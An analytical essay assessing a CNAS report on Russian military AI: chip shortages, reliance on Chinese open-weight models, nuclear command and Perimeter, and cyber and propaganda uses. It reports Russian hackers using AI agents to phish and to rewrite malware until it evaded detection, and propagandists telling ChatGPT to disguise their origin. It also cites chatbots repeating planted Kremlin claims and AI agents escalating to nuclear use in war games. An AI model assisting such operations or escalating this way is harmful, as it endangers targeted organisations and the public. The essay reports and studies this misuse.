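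Russia had its own two processor families, Baikal and Elbrus, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured both. TSMC stopped deliveries after the invasion. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that more than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal processors were stranded in Taiwan. Russia's digital development minister acknowledged in December 2022 that no factory in the country could make them. The government looked into moving production to China, but Chinese manufacturers were unwilling because they feared American penalties.

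Russian chipmakers now aim to produce 28-nanometre chips at home by 2030, according to To Vima. TSMC began mass-producing chips of that generation in 2011. These chips would be useful in many weapons and vehicles but would not replace the GPUs that Russia needs to train large models.

According to CNews, a working group under a government subcommission proposed in October 2026 allowing foreign GPUs in critical infrastructure and state systems because there were no Russian ones. According to Bondar, Putin had insisted less than a year earlier that public administration, the security services and defence must use only domestically developed AI.

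Software should be easier to replace, since it doesn't need a factory. In 2016 the government created a register of Russian software and gave listed products preference in state purchasing. But the rules mainly concerned who owned a product and how much its owner paid in foreign licence fees, and they didn't limit the use of foreign open-source code. Tax changes that took effect in 2021 gave companies another reason to register, and the register grew faster than software development. In a 2024 survey cited by The Russia Program, 30 per cent of companies said import substitution had in effect meant switching from Western software to Chinese.

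Russia's first federal AI law took effect on 1 September 2026 and makes technological independence a national goal. Stricter rules on which large models count as "sovereign" or "national" follow in March 2027, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*.

### What the parts in recovered drones show

The best data on Russia's continuing use of foreign hardware come from weapons that Ukraine has recovered. Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of the foreign electronics in them, which listed more than 5,350 components in January 2026. Bondar selected the 705 that came from drones and were relevant to AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors.

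US-based companies made about 69 per cent of the memory units, 57 per cent of the processors and 38 per cent of the sensors, or roughly 56 per cent of the total. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of the total, but about 16 per cent of the sensors. Swiss companies made more than a fifth of the processors.

The count is strong evidence that Western electronics still reach Russian drone makers despite the controls. It doesn't show that American companies sold them to Russia. Bondar classified each part by its maker's headquarters, but an American company's chip may be made in Taiwan and reach Russia through a trader in Hong Kong. The database also covers only what Ukrainians recovered and examined, so the percentages don't describe everything Russia builds.

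"AI-relevant" is also a broad category. Bondar included every processor that could in theory run AI, and the sensors include accelerometers and gyroscopes, which keep a drone stable whether or not it has AI. So not all 705 parts are evidence of autonomy, as Bondar acknowledges. The clearest evidence is the few Nvidia Jetsons found in a Shahed-136, a V2U and a ZALA reconnaissance drone.

The count supports Bendett's June 2024 remark about evasion more than it tests his claim about constraint. Measuring constraint would require knowing what Russian manufacturers tried to buy and couldn't, what they paid for the rest, and how many drones they redesigned or delayed as a result.

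### Targets for computing, money and people

Russia's updated national AI strategy sets a target of 1 exaflop of computing capacity by 2030, up from 0.073. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Bondar presents this as a plan, and there is no evidence yet that Russia will meet the target.

Even if it does, the result would be modest by the standards of leading AI companies. One H100 performs roughly a thousandth of an exaflop at the lower precision common in AI training, so about a thousand of them would reach the target if the government measures it at that precision. If it uses the high precision common in scientific simulation, Russia would need about 15 times as many. Both figures are far below the 200,000 chips that T-invariant gives as an example of a quantity grey imports could not supply.

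Land and electricity are obstacles as well as chips. Banks may need up to three years to find land for a 60-megawatt data centre in Moscow or St Petersburg, according to The Russia Program. At a conference in November 2026, Putin named electricity shortages, the state of the power grid and the supply of components as bottlenecks, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN's summary of a Reuters report.

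Public money has also fallen short of earlier plans. Buksha writes that in 2019 the government planned to spend 56.8 billion roubles from the federal budget on AI by 2024. The plan as of 2023 was to spend 24.6 billion by 2030, and expected funding from outside the budget had dropped from 160 billion to 14 billion. Buksha suspects that some spending is not public, which is plausible for military work. Still, given these figures, it is hard to put much weight on the investment funds in Bendett's account. Under the strategy, the government now expects companies to make up much of the difference by raising their annual investment in AI from 123 billion roubles to 850 billion by 2030.

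Russia aims to produce 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022. The increase would help, but new graduates can't do the work of the experienced researchers who have left, and the graduates may leave too. Russian businesses have also moved abroad, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that the most successful high-tech ones now operate outside the country. Its example is Nebius, a Dutch company set up by Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh. In 2025, Nebius signed a multi-billion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with computing power for AI.

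The armed forces may feel this loss less than civilian companies do, because most of the people they need are not AI researchers. According to Bondar, the government expects demand for nearly a million drone specialists by 2030. Most of them would be operators and technicians, and Russia can train them at home fairly quickly.

### Building on other countries' models

Open-weight models let Russian developers avoid the most expensive part of the work. A developer downloads a model that a foreign company has already trained, trains it further on Russian text, and then adjusts it for a particular job. This takes far fewer GPUs than training from scratch. The developer can run the finished model on its own machines, so no foreign supplier can switch it off.

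T-Bank, a large private Russian bank, openly built its first T-lite and T-Pro models on Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and moved to Qwen 3 for T-Pro 2.0. The Russia Program reports that the bank estimates this saves up to 90 per cent of the cost of building a model from scratch. The Russia Program also says that models from Yandex and Sber "reportedly" have Chinese foundations, but the evidence for that is weaker.

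Bondar reports that Russian developers adapt foreign models for government and military software, including Meta's Llama, the French company Mistral's models, and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. Bondar argues that Russia has deliberately chosen to concentrate on applications and leave the race for the most advanced models to others. That may be true, but Russia also has little alternative while it lacks the chips to develop such models.

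The resulting models are not among the best. In December 2025, the highest-placed Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate AI models, according to the Wall Street Journal article as reposted by Climateer Investing (2025). In September 2026, Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, and Yandex's director of AI development acknowledged that Russia was behind China and the United States, BFM.ru reported. But a chatbot ranking is weak evidence of how well models perform narrow military tasks. A program that sorts intelligence reports might be useful even if it would do badly on LM Arena.

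The supply of new open-weight models is less secure. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on AI technology, which Vivek Chilukuri saw as a sign of a possible shift away from open-weight models in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS). The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Russian developers can keep the models they have downloaded, but if Chinese companies published fewer new ones, Russian models would gradually fall further behind.

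### How much Russia depends on China

Bendett was right that Russia would rely on China, but it does so differently for chips and for AI models. China mainly passes on advanced chips made elsewhere. Bondar calls it the principal channel through which Western components have reached Russia since 2022, often with help from intermediary countries. This is why China matters so much to the supply even though Chinese companies make so few of the 705 parts. Russia would like to buy Chinese processors too. In May 2026, Gref said he hoped to run Sber's GigaChat model on them, according to Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*. For models, China is the original developer, though Russian developers could use Llama or Mistral instead.

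China may be the main supplier of the rest of the drone. The U.S. Army's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025) emphasises Chinese components that have both civilian and military uses. It cites the Institute for the Study of War's claim that in 2025 Russia used Chinese parts and intellectual property to produce up to two million small drones, as well as fibre-optic drones with a range of 50 kilometres. This is compatible with Bondar's count, which leaves out motors, batteries, airframes and cable.

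The Army paper also repeats a Ukrainian intelligence claim that Chinese firms supply AI software for Russian drones. That would be a closer form of help, but Beijing denies giving Russia direct military support, and the paper offers no technical evidence of its own. It also uses the term AI loosely. One caption describes much of the wrecked Russian equipment displayed in Kyiv in August 2022 as AI-enabled, although Bendett had written four months before the display that the drones Russia was using were remote-controlled.

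Russia and China cooperate on policy and research, but this cooperation is hard to assess. Russian and Chinese officials discussed the military use of AI in February 2024, and in January 2025 Putin told Sber to work more closely with Chinese partners. Bondar expects China to limit its help according to its own interests. China, unlike Russia, has repeatedly emphasised international limits on fully autonomous weapons.

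Iran supplied Russia with Shahed drones and the expertise to build them domestically, and the two countries signed a memorandum on AI in 2025. India has been an important source of restricted computing equipment, but Bondar found no public agreement between India and Russia on military AI. Russia is also pursuing joint research and shared data centres, both formally civilian, through BRICS, a group that also includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa.

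Kazakhstan could become a source of computing power for Russian companies. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026) reports that on 26 November 2026 the Kazakh president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Putin that Sber and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market. A month earlier, the Kazakh company Freedom Holding had announced a large order of Nvidia's B300 chips. UNN reports that a new Russian decree lets companies use data centres abroad if the security services approve. These reports don't show that any Russian company has used the Kazakh chips, but a company that rented time on them would not need to smuggle chips into Russia.

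## The report's warning to the West and its reception

Bendett does not think these constraints make Russian AI less dangerous to the West. In the CNAS report, he warns that Russia's setbacks in Ukraine may "perversely amplify" the risks, because the Kremlin will want to use AI to strengthen its asymmetric tools, which are cheap ways for a weaker state to hurt a stronger one. He adds that the more Russia sees itself falling behind, the more vulnerable it may feel, and that it may then "accept greater risk" in deploying AI.

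The argument has four steps:

- Russia is behind the United States and China in AI and will stay behind for some years.
- Russian leaders believe that they are behind.
- This belief makes them feel vulnerable.
- Because they feel vulnerable, they take more risks with AI and rely more on asymmetric tools.

Bendett supports his claim that Russia lags in AI with evidence on sanctions and the loss of specialists. The evidence about what Russian leaders believe is also reasonable. Koffler told Fox News that Putin thinks Russia will lose its sovereignty if it loses the competition in AI. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2025) cites Bendett's report for the claims that Russia already fears falling behind and that Russians still talk about AI as the Soviets would have, treating any gap as a strategic danger.

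Bendett infers Russian risk-taking from Russia's vulnerability, and he words the warning tentatively, using "may" three times in two sentences. The inference is plausible, since a government that expects to fall further behind has less reason to wait for thorough testing. But a government short of chips and engineers may be unable to deploy much, and one whose weapons have just performed worse than it expected may trust new ones less.

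Russia sent autonomous Molniya drones with unreliable target-selecting software over the city of Zaporizhzhia, which seems to fit the warning. But jamming and the low cost explain the decision equally well, and Ukraine is testing similar software even though it is ahead of Russia in military AI. Better evidence would be a case in which Russia took a risk with AI that a stronger power in the same position had declined.

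Russia's interest in asymmetric tools is easier to document, but it predates the setbacks in Ukraine. Chatham House (2021) had already described Russia as considering itself a great power in "asymmetric competition" with stronger ones. It examined electronic warfare, uncrewed systems and information warfare as the main areas for Russian investment in AI. The war may have increased this interest.

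Zatsepina describes how other countries' reactions could make matters worse. For example, Russia might add AI to its command systems for defensive reasons. The United States, unable to inspect the software, would assume the worst and build more of its own, and Russia would then feel even further behind. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, and it can raise the danger even if nobody is reckless.

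Bendett's only advice in the executive summary is that Russia's efforts deserve "close and continued scrutiny". *Averting AI Armageddon*, a 2025 CNAS report by Jacob Stokes and three co-authors in the same series, has a longer list of recommendations for American policymakers, all about AI and nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear command and Perimeter

Bendett thinks Russia is likely to use AI in the "command, control, management, and use" of its nuclear forces. He told Fox News that officials repeatedly describe AI as a tool for analysis and decision-making, and that the nuclear forces will therefore be part of the same effort. According to Zatsepina, he also found public signs of Russian interest in AI for nuclear-related surveillance, command support and damage assessment after a strike.

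In 2021, experts at a Russian MOD research centre wrote that decisions about using strategic nuclear forces needed to be supported by analysis of the political and military situation, "definitely using AI". Officials would still make the final decision. Zatsepina quotes this from Shakirov's survey of Russian writing, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (European Leadership Network, 2023).

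Bendett finds further evidence that Russia wants to keep people involved in Perimeter, the Cold War system meant to allow a nuclear response if the leadership is incapacitated. According to War on the Rocks, Perimeter would monitor for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if communications failed, automatically pass launch authority to the lower-level official operating it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green explain in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) that this bypassed the normal layers of command but left the final decision to the officer on duty.

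A leader warned of incoming missiles has only minutes to act. Launching on a false warning would start a nuclear war by mistake, but if the warning is true, waiting may mean that Russia never retaliates. Perimeter might prevent a war by letting the leader wait, because Russia could still retaliate after his death. Bendett therefore writes that it is "meant to reduce the risk of miscalculation on both sides". He also thinks its continued existence implies a preference for semiautomatic systems over fully automated ones.

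That last inference is weak. Governments keep old nuclear systems for many reasons, including the cost and danger of replacing them, and Perimeter's designers did not have modern AI to choose or reject. The 2021 statement is better evidence of what Russia prefers today, as is CSIS's finding that under Russian doctrine AI supports commanders, who keep formal authority.

The officer on duty may also be a poor safeguard, because he would be cut off from his superiors, have few ways to check whether the attack was real, and already have the authority to launch. In an extract from their book published in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, Buchanan and Imbrie argue that both sides' growing reliance on automation during the Cold War made an accidental launch more likely.

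A government could also use automation to threaten its opponents. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out that a state can commit itself to nuclear escalation by announcing that an attack on its defences would trigger it automatically. Opponents may find the threat more believable if nobody can call it off. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) examines automated nuclear systems as tools of coercion, with Putin's and Dmitry Medvedev's nuclear threats over Ukraine as part of its background. If Bendett is right that Russia feels increasingly vulnerable, it has more reason to want such a threat, but that incentive doesn't show that Russia plans to automate a launch.

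Even if Perimeter reduces miscalculation, the AI that Bendett expects could increase it. Perimeter gives leaders more time, whereas decision-support software appeals largely because it lets them act sooner. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warns that military AI, even without a direct nuclear role, may push decision-makers to react faster and so raise the risk of error.

Zatsepina worries mainly about software that works as designed but misreads the other side. The Russian term usually translated as "deterrence", *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" and can include acting before an opponent does. Under its 2024 nuclear policy, Russia also tries to keep opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. Software built on Western assumptions might mistake a Russian signal for preparations to attack, and Russian software could make the reverse mistake.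 Zatsepina cites a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents playing war games tended to escalate and sometimes used nuclear weapons, but acknowledges that such experiments are limited and stylised.

Other researchers think AI could make nuclear war less likely by detecting threats more reliably. Zatsepina replies that the stabilising uses depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which the nuclear powers lack. That is a good objection to using AI for diplomacy or arms control, but a warning system with fewer false alarms would help even if neither side trusted the other. It is difficult to prove that a system has fewer false alarms, though, because engineers have no data from real nuclear attacks and governments keep many near misses secret.

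*Averting AI Armageddon* treats human control as a matter of degree. It argues that the risk depends on the role people play, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. It recommends that Washington develop criteria for the role people must play in each nuclear-related process and pursue crisis-management arrangements with Russia and China. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. Zatsepina considers similar progress with Russia unlikely in the near term.

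### Information and cyber operations

Bendett relies on public statements for his claim that the Russian government puts significant emphasis on AI in information and cyber operations. He is more cautious about actual use, writing only that the military is "potentially" using AI. Researchers and AI companies have since published much better evidence.

In June 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, published *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare*, by Claudia Wallner, Simon Copeland and Antonio Giustozzi. The study examines what Russian influence operators say to each other about AI in Russian-linked online channels, including those of Wagner affiliates, hacktivists and influencers. People in these channels shared practical advice and recruited others with technical skills. Many also worried that Western dominance of AI could be used to turn Russian public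 opinion. The study supports Bendett's account of Russian anxiety and shows that interest in AI extends well beyond official statements, but it does not assess senior intelligence planning.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes in detail how a group of Russian hackers used them against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

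The hackers had automated most of the work. AI agents registered web domains, sent deceptive emails and watched for people who fell for them. If a security product detected the group's malware, the agents rewrote and retested it until it was no longer detected. People mainly stepped in to refine the instructions. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker could now, at least in theory, get around new defences faster than defenders can introduce them.

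The group repeatedly targeted drone technology. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers and stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. Russia's autonomous drones need this kind of software, so the theft could help Russia catch up if the material reached Russian manufacturers.

One campaign doesn't show how much Russian espionage depends on AI. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse. The company also can't observe Russians who run open-weight models on their own computers.

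The hackers took a risk by working through an American company that could detect them, stop them and share its findings with the authorities. That fits Bendett's warning, but Anthropic also caught criminals and a hacktivist using its models in similar ways. The models are useful enough to explain why the hackers took the risk, even without a particular Russian sense of weakness. Russia's technological lag also matters less for this kind of hacking than for chip-making, because a hacker only needs access to somebody else's model.

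The evidence on propaganda is less impressive. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that published a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. People very likely in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting it, and told the model to hide signs that they were Russian. AI had a supporting role in the campaign, and OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere, some under the names of people who had not written them.

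The posts typically got few views, though related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI thought the institution mattered more than its current audience because the operators could expand it later. In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) had already described a larger content operation run through accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar. These accounts translated and generated material for Rybar and apparently for other accounts on X and Telegram with no open connection to Rybar.

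Ilya Klishin argues in the Carnegie Endowment's *In the Kremlin’s AI Propaganda Blitz, the Noise Is the Signal* (2026) that Russia's AI propaganda is fragmented, chaotic and often illogical. He suggests this disorder may help the Kremlin by making the propaganda look more like genuine public debate. That could be true, but to show that it works, researchers would still need evidence that people believed the material or changed their behaviour.

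Russian propaganda can also reach people through chatbots that Russia does not control. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because they had little or no mainstream news coverage. On contested subjects, both repeated disputed or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of their answers. Because of how the subjects were chosen, the figure is a poor guide to how chatbots answer ordinary questions, but the test does show that a propagandist can influence a chatbot's answers just by publishing web pages on a neglected subject.

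None of this is unique to Russia. WDBO reports that Anthropic found nine influence operations, including some from Iran, Turkey, South Asia and Africa. Tucker (2026) writes in *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones, cyberattack bots* that the Trump administration is not acting on the companies' warnings.

### How others have used the report

Press coverage made the nuclear part of the report more prominent and more certain. In June 2024, Fox News wrote that the Russian military wants to make semiautomated decisions, and reported that Bendett put AI in nuclear command at the top of Russia's list. In the executive summary, he calls that use "likely" and identifies drones as a key emphasis. Fox News also introduced Perimeter as if it were an example of AI. It strengthened the warning again in the description of its video interview, *CNAS expert discusses Russia's ambitions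 for AI dominance*, writing that obstacles "could force" Russian officials to pursue risky alternatives, whereas Bendett had written that vulnerability "may lead" them to accept more risk.

The CNAS press release presented nuclear command as a possible part of Russia's emphasis on information and cyber operations, although Bendett makes separate claims about the two and has different evidence for each.

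John Amble interviewed Bendett about the report on a podcast from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Amble asked how far Russia had got with AI, how sanctions had affected its research, and how its military leaders wanted to use AI on the battlefield. These topics are closer to the report's main subject than nuclear automation is.

*Russia's AI Gambit*, a commentary in OODA Loop by the retired CIA officer Rick de la Torre, is much more alarming than Bendett's report. De la Torre credits the report with showing that Russia makes up for its lag by "weaponizing AI for disinformation, cyberattacks, and autonomous warfare". His examples include interference in the 2016 American election, attacks on Ukraine's power grid, the SolarWinds hack and hypersonic missiles. None of these appears in the report's executive summary or introduction, and de la Torre offers no evidence that AI played a part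 in them. The commentary also omits Bendett's doubts about whether Russia had used AI-enabled weapons at all, so its more aggressive picture is best attributed to de la Torre.

Scholars have mostly used the report as a source on Russian thinking. Puranen and Kukkola list it among ten studies of Chinese and Russian military AI. Zatsepina relies on it more heavily, citing specific pages on Russia's fear of falling behind and on AI in nuclear command to support a separate argument about deterrence. There are few reviews or detailed criticisms of the report, and few citations of it in government policy.
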